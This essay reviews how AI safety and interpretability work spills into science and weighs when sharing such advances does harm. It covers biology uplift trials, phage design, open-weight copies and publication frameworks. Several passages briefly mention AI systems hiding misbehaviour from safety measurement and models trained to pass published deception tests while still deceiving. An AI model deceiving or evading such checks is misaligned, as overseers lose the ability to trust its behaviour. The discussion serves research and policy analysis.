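Looking inside a model can reveal new science only if the model has learned some. Several careful studies suggest that a model can predict well, and even contain much recognisable scientific information, without having learned the causes that scientists want to understand.

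Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to find 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT, two models of gene activity each trained on about 30 million human cells. About half of the Geneformer features matched a concept in biological databases, such as cell division or DNA repair. Removing one of these features usually disrupted the model's predictions for the matching genes more than for others.

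The harder test concerned transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which scientists had turned down genes one at a time. If Geneformer had learned how genes control one another, turning down a transcription factor should have changed features connected with the genes it controls. At least one feature changed in 92 of 100 cases, so the model did respond to the disturbance in the cell, but the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of 48 transcription factors. Training the autoencoder on a wider range of tissues raised this to 5 of 48 at best, and mostly for different factors, so the increase looks more like chance than improvement.

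Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which gene controls which. The database of known targets is incomplete, so some correct responses may have been counted as failures. Even so, the result fell far short of the study's 30% threshold for success.

The physics example is simpler because the right answer is well known. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of planets' positions in new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (an R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions.

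Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None matched Newton's law, and some didn't depend on distance at all. When Vafa and colleagues ran the same search on a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search recovered Newton's law every time. They think the orbit model had learned a collection of shortcuts, each good enough for the case at hand.

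Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the model. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions looked no more alike than two distant ones. A model that can't represent distance properly can't find a law that depends on it. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it began to represent forces, as Newton did.

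So a model of this type can learn the physics, which is encouraging. However, Liu and colleagues already knew the physics they were looking for. Restricting the model to recent positions helps because a planet's next position depends only on its latest movements in Newton's mechanics. Researchers studying Alzheimer's don't know which restriction would push a model towards the true causes.

Posner and colleagues conclude more broadly from such cases that interpretability is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". If training rewards only prediction, the model may contain no explanation to extract, however good the tools become. They argue that developers should instead design models from the start to learn reusable mechanisms.

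This objection is much stronger for drug development than for biomarkers. A biomarker only has to track a disease reliably in new patients, not cause it, so a model that has learned only correlations can still point to a good one. Goodfire claims no more than this when it describes interpretability as a way of sorting hypotheses before testing them. In drug development, changing something that merely accompanies the disease would not help the patient.

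The tools can also mislead researchers about what they have found. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of features, so researchers often ask a language model to sort through them. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this approach on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. The language model judged whether the examples that activated each feature shared a pattern, and 17 of 141 features passed. But a crude rule based only on which amino acids were present did slightly better than the language model. Some of the 17 features corresponded to real functional sites, such as places where proteins bind zinc, but biologists already knew about these.

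### Weather, fish and butterflies

Interpretability research on AI models of the atmosphere is recent, and most of it concerns weather forecasting, not long-term climate. The main subject is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model for forecasts up to ten days ahead. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), MacMillan and Ouellette trained sparse autoencoders on GraphCast and found features for tropical cyclones and for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to places like California. Other features tracked sea ice and the daily and seasonal cycles. By changing a feature, they could make the hurricanes in GraphCast's forecasts stronger or weaker. This is better evidence that the model uses the feature than a correlation would be.

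They had no success with atmospheric blocking, in which a stationary weather system keeps conditions the same over a region for days. Their best feature had an F1 score of 0.1 out of 1. F1 combines the share of events a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This gap is significant because blocking causes some of the worst heatwaves.

Two studies extend the approach. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) introduced a more flexible autoencoder and found one feature for European heatwaves and another for western Pacific cyclones, though the autoencoder wasn't trained to find either. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (October 2026) compared 3,589 GraphCast features with the position, intensity and pressure structure of cyclones.

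Meteorologists already had names for everything on these lists, so none of it is a new discovery about the atmosphere. Finding a representation of a cyclone inside a weather model is still a good check on the method, and forecasters might trust a model more if they can see that it represents storms sensibly. But a model built to forecast next week's weather isn't an obvious place to look for how the climate will change over decades.

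Ecology is at a similar stage. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) started with a general-purpose image model not trained specifically for biology. On photographs of fish, their autoencoder produced features for body parts such as the head and the dorsal fin, without labels for these parts.

Beattie and colleagues also studied *Heliconius* butterflies, whose subspecies can be hard to tell apart because they mimic one another's wing patterns. They compared every image of one subspecies with every image of the other and ranked the features by how often each activated more strongly on the first. This measure is AUROC, rescaled so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation. The top-ranked features included the marks that experts use to distinguish the subspecies. The researchers deliberately chose traits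 that were already known so that they could check the answers, and they leave the search for unknown ones to future work.

### A laboratory improvement from a safety evaluation

Safety evaluations, like interpretability, can benefit other sciences. They can produce useful results directly, because one way to find out whether a model could help someone do dangerous work is to test how well it does similar but harmless work.

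OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes a test of whether GPT-5 could improve molecular cloning, a routine technique in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria to be copied. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and they started with a commercial kit and a harmless gene for a fluorescent protein. They measured success by the number of correct copies obtained from a fixed amount of DNA.

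In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten variations on the joining step, for a total of 44 reactions. Scientists carried them out and returned the results, and GPT-5 used the best results to make its next proposals. The prompts stayed the same and the scientists offered no ideas, so any improvement could be credited to the model. For the second step, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 made 13 suggestions in a single round.

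The best procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original. Adding two proteins that help matching ends of DNA come together improved the joining step by a factor of 2.6. This was the more novel idea, and OpenAI believes nobody had combined these proteins in a laboratory method before. Most of the gain came from a much simpler change: concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA improved the second step by a factor of 36. Other scientists had already published a similar approach.

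The final figures come from three independent repetitions. This is reassuring because many reactions that looked good in the first single-run screening did worse when the scientists repeated them. OpenAI doesn't expect the new joining method to replace the standard one, which is simpler and more robust, for most purposes. Miles Wang of OpenAI still called the result "really exciting" in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

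The study compared GPT-5's procedures with the kit's standard instructions, so it also didn't measure uplift, which would require comparing scientists with and without the model. A good molecular biologist with 57 attempts and permission to change anything might also have beaten the instructions by a wide margin.

OpenAI presents this result as both a benefit and a warning. It kept the experiment small and harmless because better biological reasoning could help someone make a weapon, and it used the findings in risk assessments under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The improved protocol is easy to share because it makes an ordinary procedure work better, but GPT-5's ability to improve protocols is dual-use because someone could also apply it to a harmful procedure. OpenAI has since developed this ability further in GPT-Rosalind, a model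 for the life sciences.

### Scientist AI

The examples so far are accidental or indirect benefits of safety work. In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and his colleagues proposed a safer AI design, "Scientist AI", that is also meant to help science from the outset. They argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the greatest danger comes from AI agents, systems that pursue goals of their own in the world. Scientist AI would only explain and predict.

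The design has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. The system would not settle on one favourite theory. It would weight each by how well the evidence supports it:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose there are two theories about a disease, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The first gives a drug a 90% chance of working and the second gives it 20%. The system would answer 69% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2). A researcher could see that the theories disagree sharply about this drug, which makes testing it a good way to find out which theory is right.

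Bengio and colleagues hope this would make the system safer and more useful. An AI that reports its uncertainty honestly and has no stake in the outcome should have less reason to deceive people. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if that risk is too high. The design also partly answers Posner and colleagues' objection, since its training would aim at explanations from the start.

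The 2025 Scientist AI paper is a research plan and doesn't test a working system. Bengio launched a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. One likely component is generative flow networks, which his group introduced in 2021. These networks learn to produce candidates in proportion to their scores, and the first paper used them to propose molecules. But choosing among molecules with a known scoring rule is far easier than weighing every plausible theory about a disease, and the full design doesn't yet appear to have produced a public scientific result.

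Even if the system had no goals, people could still use it to do harm. Someone could ask it which action would best achieve a harmful goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. If it did explain the causes of disease better than today's models, its answers would help both a drug company and someone trying to make a disease worse.

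## How could sharing an advance do harm?

Sharing an advance can do harm in three ways. Someone may use it to hurt people. It may speed up AI development before safeguards are ready, even if everyone who uses it means well. Others may also make copies that have no safeguards, and the original developer can't limit or withdraw those copies.

The best evidence concerns deliberate misuse, mostly in biology, and comes from tests of general-purpose models. Nobody appears to have measured how much a by-product of safety research would help someone do harm.

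### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, and randomly split them into two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the small models that normally flag forbidden requests and answers.

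For eight weeks, both groups worked on harmless versions of the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is too small to show whether AI helped or hindered them.

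The trial also can't rule out a real effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Some other results favoured AI. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

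Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true figure under the model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been a slight hindrance or a substantial help. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes a very large effect look unlikely.

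Experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected more participants to finish the core sequence, predicting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That result is hypothetical, but their judgement suggests how much uplift they would find alarming.

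The trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. But a determined attacker might have more time, more skill or better AI than the participants. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### Why tests on a computer give higher figures

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. They studied 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one longer task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the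 longest tasks.

AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they rose from about 0.05 to about 0.20.

Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions about failed experiments, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison doesn't show that AI made novices as capable as virologists. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores of 55% to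 61% for the latest models on the virology test.

The difference in tasks is a likely explanation for why Zhang and colleagues found so much more uplift than Hong and colleagues. Better AI can't explain it, because novices in both studies used many of the same models. A test question states what the novice has to work out, and a model can write the complete answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and then carry out the advice by hand. A mistake in the laboratory can also ruin all the work that follows, while a wrong answer on a test affects only that question. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

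AI also didn't help with every computer task. On a long virology exercise, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper on the subject, and they think this left AI with less to contribute. If so, AI helped with the other tasks partly by finding the right information.

### Is practical skill a reliable barrier?

Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people can't easily learn from text. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that it limits what AI can do for a would-be attacker. Biologists learn by failing repeatedly under a mentor, and a student can need more than 50 attempts just to move small amounts of liquid accurately. Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, disagree. They argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest forms of misuse need only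 basic laboratory skills.

Lack of practical skill seems to have been only part of the problem in Hong and colleagues' trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which requires only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

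Only 29 people used the right pieces with the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. That is 41% at the practical stage, compared with 21% if all 56 are counted. The 29 may have been more careful in general, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%. Still, some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique happened because people were following a bad plan. Joe Torres, who worked on the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

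Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but checking their advice doesn't show how well novices could follow it.

Automation could also reduce the practical skill a person needs. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks, includes a laboratory check in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University went further with AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and they didn't test whether a novice could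 do anything dangerous.

### Newer models and more skilled users

No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results, developers had released newer models than the ones tested. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, points out that in-depth studies often don't fit into companies' release schedules.

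For newer models, the public therefore has to rely largely on what developers say. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests behind these judgements. But Anthropic has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that makes its product harder to sell, so the admission deserves to be taken seriously.

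The statement also concerns different people from those in the trials. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and act on the result. Hong and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may explain why AI has helped trained researchers more than it helped the novices in their trial. A small average benefit to novices is therefore weak evidence about what the same model could do for a well-funded group with trained staff. Such groups are far fewer than novices, but each starts much closer to being able to cause serious harm.

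### Designing viruses that kill bacteria

A technique that is useful in medicine can sometimes also be misused. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on DNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced working phages that infected and killed *E. coli*.

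Doctors sometimes use phages to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, so designing new phages could save lives. Bacteria also evolve resistance to phages, and a model that can quickly propose replacements would help keep a treatment effective.

A method for designing one kind of virus might also work for another. Phages don't infect people, and the experiment doesn't show that the models could design a virus that does. Evo 2's developers deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data. But Evo 2 has open weights, so other people can train it further on the excluded data. According to the Hindustan Times, even a fairly small model can design phages or toxins after further training on detailed biological data.

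This example is connected to safety research because Goodfire used Evo 2 to predict the effects of genetic variants. Goodfire's explanations of variants are meant for doctors and don't show how to design a virus. But a future interpretability tool that showed how to control what a DNA model generates could help people design both phages and more dangerous viruses.

### Speeding up AI development

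A training method may be impossible to use as a weapon and still do harm by bringing dangerous systems closer. This is the tech-tree sense of dual-use. The argument depends on how long people would have to live with a dangerous ability before safeguards against it were ready:

unprotected period = date safeguards are ready − date the ability arrives.

Suppose a dangerous AI ability would arrive in 24 months and the safeguards against it in 30, leaving six months without protection. A newly published method speeds up AI research. It brings the ability forward by six months but the safeguards by only three, so the unprotected period grows to nine months. If the method had brought the safeguards forward by more than six months, publishing it would have made people safer.

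*Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives two reasons why safeguards might not keep up. The first, already raised about automated safety researchers, is that progress is harder to measure in safety than in capability, particularly if an AI system hides its misbehaviour. The second is that people and institutions take time to respond. It already takes years to understand a new technology and agree on rules for it, and workers who lose their jobs need time to retrain. Governments in a hurry may pass rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. On this view, faster progress is itself a harm because it leaves society less time to respond, and better technology can't easily make up for that.

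One reply is that the benefits also arrive sooner. If faster AI research brings a cancer treatment forward by a year, it helps people who would otherwise have died waiting. The harm done by delay should therefore be counted along with the harm done by speed. This reply is strongest for advances that mainly help a particular science, and weaker for general training methods, which bring forward harmful abilities along with useful ones.

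Faster AI research may also help defenders more than attackers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives the example of AI forecasting that predicts when and how malicious people might attack. If researchers can automate forecasting more easily than weapons work, faster AI research would leave defenders better prepared. The effect on software security is less certain, because it depends on whether defenders can use a flaw-finding model and repair their systems before intruders use it. Rapid progress might also push governments into reforms they would otherwise have put off.

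Dangerous abilities might also go unused because using them would be disastrous for everyone. Some scholars believe this happened with nuclear weapons, though others dispute this. The comparison is a poor one for AI that small groups could use, because deterrence works badly against attackers whom nobody can identify or who have little to lose.

There is little evidence on which side gains more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies track how much AI speeds up their safety research compared with their capability research, which implies that outsiders currently have little information about this. Limited computing power could hold back progress even when methods improve.

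The size of the effect also depends on the advance. RLHF helped create a mass market for chatbots, so it plausibly made later systems arrive noticeably sooner. Most published safety methods have had far less influence, and any acceleration from a typical paper is probably too small to measure, although many small contributions could add up. The effect is also smaller if someone else would soon have discovered the same thing, since publishing an idea a month before a rival does can't speed up the field by much more than a month.

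### Copies without safeguards

A developer's safeguards protect only the systems it controls. Others can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. A hosted model's abilities can also spread if others distil them into another model or independently build and publish an equally capable one.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus puts open models 3 to 12 months behind closed ones. A company that keeps a dangerous new ability off the market can therefore expect a comparable one to be available for download in roughly that time.

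Whether that delay is long enough depends on what people do with it. In three months, the maintainers of a major program could fix many of the flaws a model had found. But three months is far too short to develop a vaccine or pass most laws, and even a year may be too short. Even a brief restriction on a cyber ability can therefore be worthwhile, but the same delay for a biological ability achieves less unless preparations are already under way.

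The gap between closed and open models may differ a lot from the average for any one ability. A specialised open model could catch up sooner in its field, especially if it trains on better data. The gap could also grow if the leading open developers stopped publishing their weights. Once an equally capable open model exists, continuing to restrict the closed one does little to reduce the marginal risk and still inconveniences honest users.

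For a method, there may be almost no delay, because the explanation is available to everyone as soon as it is published. Researchers sometimes try to keep some control by describing a tool without releasing its code or weights. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such tools. They gave the agents a limited description of a biological AI tool, the data to train it and a fixed amount of time and computing power, but no internet access.

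The agents came close to matching the original ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape. For a molecule-design tool whose code has never been public, they matched or beat the published score for producing chemically valid molecules. That measure is fairly undemanding, because a valid molecule can still be useless. No agent clearly succeeded in rebuilding RFdiffusion3, a much more complex protein-design tool.

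Some agents may have remembered details of the public tools from training, which would make rebuilding them look easier than it is. But giving the agents a full paper instead of just the abstract helped only modestly with ProteinMPNN and made no consistent difference with the other tools, so leaving details out of a paper may protect a simple tool less than its developers expect.

The agents didn't have to find or produce the training data, which can be the hardest part of building a biological tool. *ReproBAIT* recommends more research on reducing misuse by controlling access to data. If a tool depends on measurements that only a few laboratories hold, those laboratories may be able to limit its spread even after the method is public.

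## How should one decide whether to publish?

Full publication is a reasonable default for safety research, because most results contain little that an attacker or a reckless developer could use. The decision is harder for the few results that could do serious harm, and depends largely on whether a defence can follow quickly and how soon somebody else would find the same thing. Nobody appears to have tested a decision method against past releases, so the main frameworks rely on argument and on comparisons with other fields.

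### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Computer security has a well-established practice for publishing dangerous knowledge, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program first privately tells the company that maintains it. The company writes a patch (a correction to the code), and the researcher publishes the details once the patch is out or a deadline passes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days. Without a deadline, a slow company could leave its customers exposed indefinitely.

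Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe how the computer-security practice of responsible disclosure shaped an early dispute about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but held back the weights of its larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them also drew on computer security, contrasting OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that is common when disclosing software flaws.

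Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers took arguments about disclosing software vulnerabilities from computer security without checking whether they apply to AI research. They propose comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

An attacker benefits only from knowledge that he can use and couldn't have obtained otherwise. The people who gain most are therefore moderately capable ones, who can apply the finding but couldn't have made it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what is published. A new scientific insight is most useful to experts who had nearly reached it, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and trained weights help those who can't afford the computing power. Leaving the code out of a paper may therefore stop an amateur but do almost nothing to stop a government laboratory.

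Defenders benefit from publication only if it leads to a defence that works and that people adopt. Software makes both likely, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, so publishing it gives them less.

Some other fields have no equivalent of a software patch. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge is very useful for making a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

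Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the lock problem because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone relied on people recognising one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects AI-generated material may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every telephone call would require extensive surveillance. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

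The paper makes a good case for examining each field separately, but its main examples are fake text and fake voices, and disclosure practices for software suit some newer AI abilities better than they suit these. If an AI system finds flaws in a web browser, its developer can report each one to the browser's maintainers and publish it after they have patched it. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, works for the flaws but gives little reason to publish the system, because intruders could use it to look for flaws that nobody has patched yet.

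The comparison also covers only security. It leaves out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth, which Shevlane and Dafoe say could outweigh a loss of security. Their main analysis concerns deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to accidents by replacing the attacker with someone careless. That version suits a training method that might speed up AI development, where the risk comes from a hasty developer and the defence would have to be an improvement in the technology itself.

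### What would others know anyway?

The marginal risk of a release is the harm expected with it minus the harm that would happen without it. This is easy to estimate if the same knowledge is already public, but much harder if researchers are only predicting that somebody else will publish it soon.

*Project Proposal*, a forum post about weighing the safety and capability effects of research, says the best argument for not worrying about capabilities is that if one researcher doesn't do the work, another probably will, likely within six months. Its author had avoided some ambitious capability projects and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards. But the post says nobody has evaluated the argument systematically. Researchers have an obvious motive to believe it, because it lets them continue their work.

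Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should leave this prediction out of the decision. They recommend asking "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They give the same answer to researchers who say their paper adds little to the existing literature. If ten groups each publish a tenth of a dangerous procedure because they think their own part hardly matters, the whole procedure becomes public.

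This rule can work poorly when the rest of the field ignores it. If a group withholds a finding and a rival publishes it a week later, the group has given up some benefit and prevented almost no harm. The disagreement is about whether one group's restraint influences others.

A sensible compromise is to treat existing knowledge and predicted publications differently. Researchers cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a group deciding whether to publish should give the model's existence full weight. A rival might still agree to delay a future paper, so the group should give a predicted paper weight only if it has specific evidence for the prediction, such as a rival's draft or a series of near-simultaneous discoveries in the field.

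The decision also depends on which attackers would have the knowledge anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that one should consider all potential attackers, most of whom have far fewer experts and computers than a government. Even if a hostile government could make the finding itself, as defenders of publication sometimes point out, publishing it could still help these other attackers.

### Favouring advances that protect

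Differential technology development means trying to get protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002. It can be a reason to publish something faster, unlike a general wish to slow technology down.

For publication, the principle suggests releasing the defence first. Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers work harder on defensive tools and share them more widely than their other work. Even this needs care, because defensive knowledge can help attackers. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its output. When they used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that passed were harder to detect afterwards. Someone with free access to the detector could do the same.

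For more basic research, MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) draws two comparisons. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that was then working mainly on the theory of alignment. The first comparison is with interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number instead of a single value. The user can then be sure how large the error might be, but the computer doesn't calculate any faster. MIRI says it should spread insights like this as widely as possible if alignment research produces them.

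The second comparison is with probability theory, which is not enough on its own to recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering the machine-learning methods that do this. An alignment insight of this kind could lead to more capable AI years later, in a way its discoverers never considered.

The principle is often hard to apply because people can't tell in advance which kind of insight they have. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* argues that the theory of neural networks doesn't divide neatly into one branch for building powerful AI and another for directing it. If so, researchers might not learn which of the two an insight helped more until years after publishing it. Differential development is therefore a much better guide for tools with an obvious protective use, such as software that screens orders for dangerous DNA, than for discoveries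 about how neural networks work.

### Deciding case by case in interpretability

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote that post in 2023, partly because the H3 language model had led some safety researchers to worry about interpretability's effect on capabilities. They think there is no general answer. They suggest that researchers compare how easily a result could advance alignment with how much it could advance capabilities, and at first show riskier results only to a few trusted people.

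In one rough ranking, foundational insights into how networks work call for the most caution, because they can lead to new designs or training methods. Methods that only detect something, such as probes, seem less risky. A paper that finds another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Researchers who are unsure should ask someone more senior, and newcomers shouldn't worry much about a first project.

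Hobbhahn and Chan expect a small number of findings to have most of the effect, whether good or bad. A team that has published five minor results without causing harm therefore can't conclude that a major one will also be harmless.

Hobbhahn and Chan also identify a danger specific to safety research. If researchers publish every test they have for deception, developers may train models to pass those tests, and the models could still deceive people in other ways. They would therefore keep some tests in reserve. Secrecy helps keep such tests useful, whether or not the tests could help anyone build a more capable model.

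One objection in the comments is that this is far too cautious. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so a published result should speed up interpretability proportionally much more. That argument is convincing for an ordinary interpretability paper, which is useful mainly to other interpretability researchers. It is less convincing for the rare result that improves training directly, because capabilities researchers could apply it with far more people and computing power.

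Another objection to secrecy is that it can slow the improvement of tools. A commenter called 1a3orn argues that much of interpretability consists of building software, though people imagine it as a search for one great insight. Software improves because thousands of users complain about it, fix it and add to it. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if, five years from now, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. The six months is a guess, but the trade would be worthwhile if the tools brought adequate safeguards forward by even more.

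James Payor takes the opposite view in the same thread. He admires Anthropic's research on the mechanisms inside transformers, but expects that publishing it was "pretty harmful", because it also inspired people to design better models. He would recruit researchers through invitation-only workshops. He says not much has happened yet in either direction, so the record so far neither supports nor refutes his forecast.

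Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda argue that if a result would be too dangerous to publish, it would often have been better to work on something else. This is good advice when the danger is foreseeable, because a result that nobody has produced can't leak. But some dangerous results are unintended by-products of other research, so choosing projects carefully can't prevent all of them.

### A worked example

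Some invented numbers show how these considerations combine. Suppose that publishing a finding in full would bring 10 units of benefit and 15 units of harm a year until others rediscover it. Sharing it only with selected people would keep 70% of the benefit and 20% of the harm. If rediscovery takes one year, the results are:

| Choice | Benefit | Harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 10 | 15 | −5 |
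| Restricted sharing | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricted sharing is clearly best here. To see when full publication would be better, let H be the yearly harm it causes:

10 − H > 7 − 0.2H

3 > 0.8H

H < 3.75.

Full publication would do more good than harm whenever H is below 10, but restricted sharing would do even better when H is between 3.75 and 10. Publication can therefore be good on balance without being the best choice.

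The options differ less in value when others would soon find the same thing. If they would find it after six months, full publication comes to −2.5 and restricted sharing to +2. If they would find it after one month, the figures are about −0.4 and +0.3, so the choice hardly matters. Restricted sharing also takes work to arrange. If that work lowers its value by 1 unit, restricted sharing beats silence only when rediscovery would take more than three months.

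The result depends heavily on how well the restriction works. With the original figures, restricted sharing becomes worse than sharing nothing if more than about 47% (7/15) of the harm gets through. Anyone proposing restricted sharing therefore needs evidence about leaks and misuse by approved users.

A good defence can reverse the ranking. Suppose defenders who learn of the finding can stop all the harm after three months, under either full publication or restricted sharing. Over a year, the harm from full publication falls from 15 to 3.75, and the two options tie at +6.25. If the defence arrives any sooner, full publication is better. But restricting the finding for three months and then publishing it scores higher than either, at +8.5, with +1 from the restricted period and +7.5 from the remaining nine months, when the benefit continues and the harm has stopped. Coordinated vulnerability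 disclosure follows the same sequence.

The weakest part of any such calculation is the estimate of harm. An average of about 15 could mean that 99 findings in 100 do 5 units of harm and one does 1,000. Someone who published such findings would usually see a net gain of 5 and might conclude that the rule against publishing them was foolish. Hobbhahn and Chan describe this problem, and a short record of harmless publications can't solve it.

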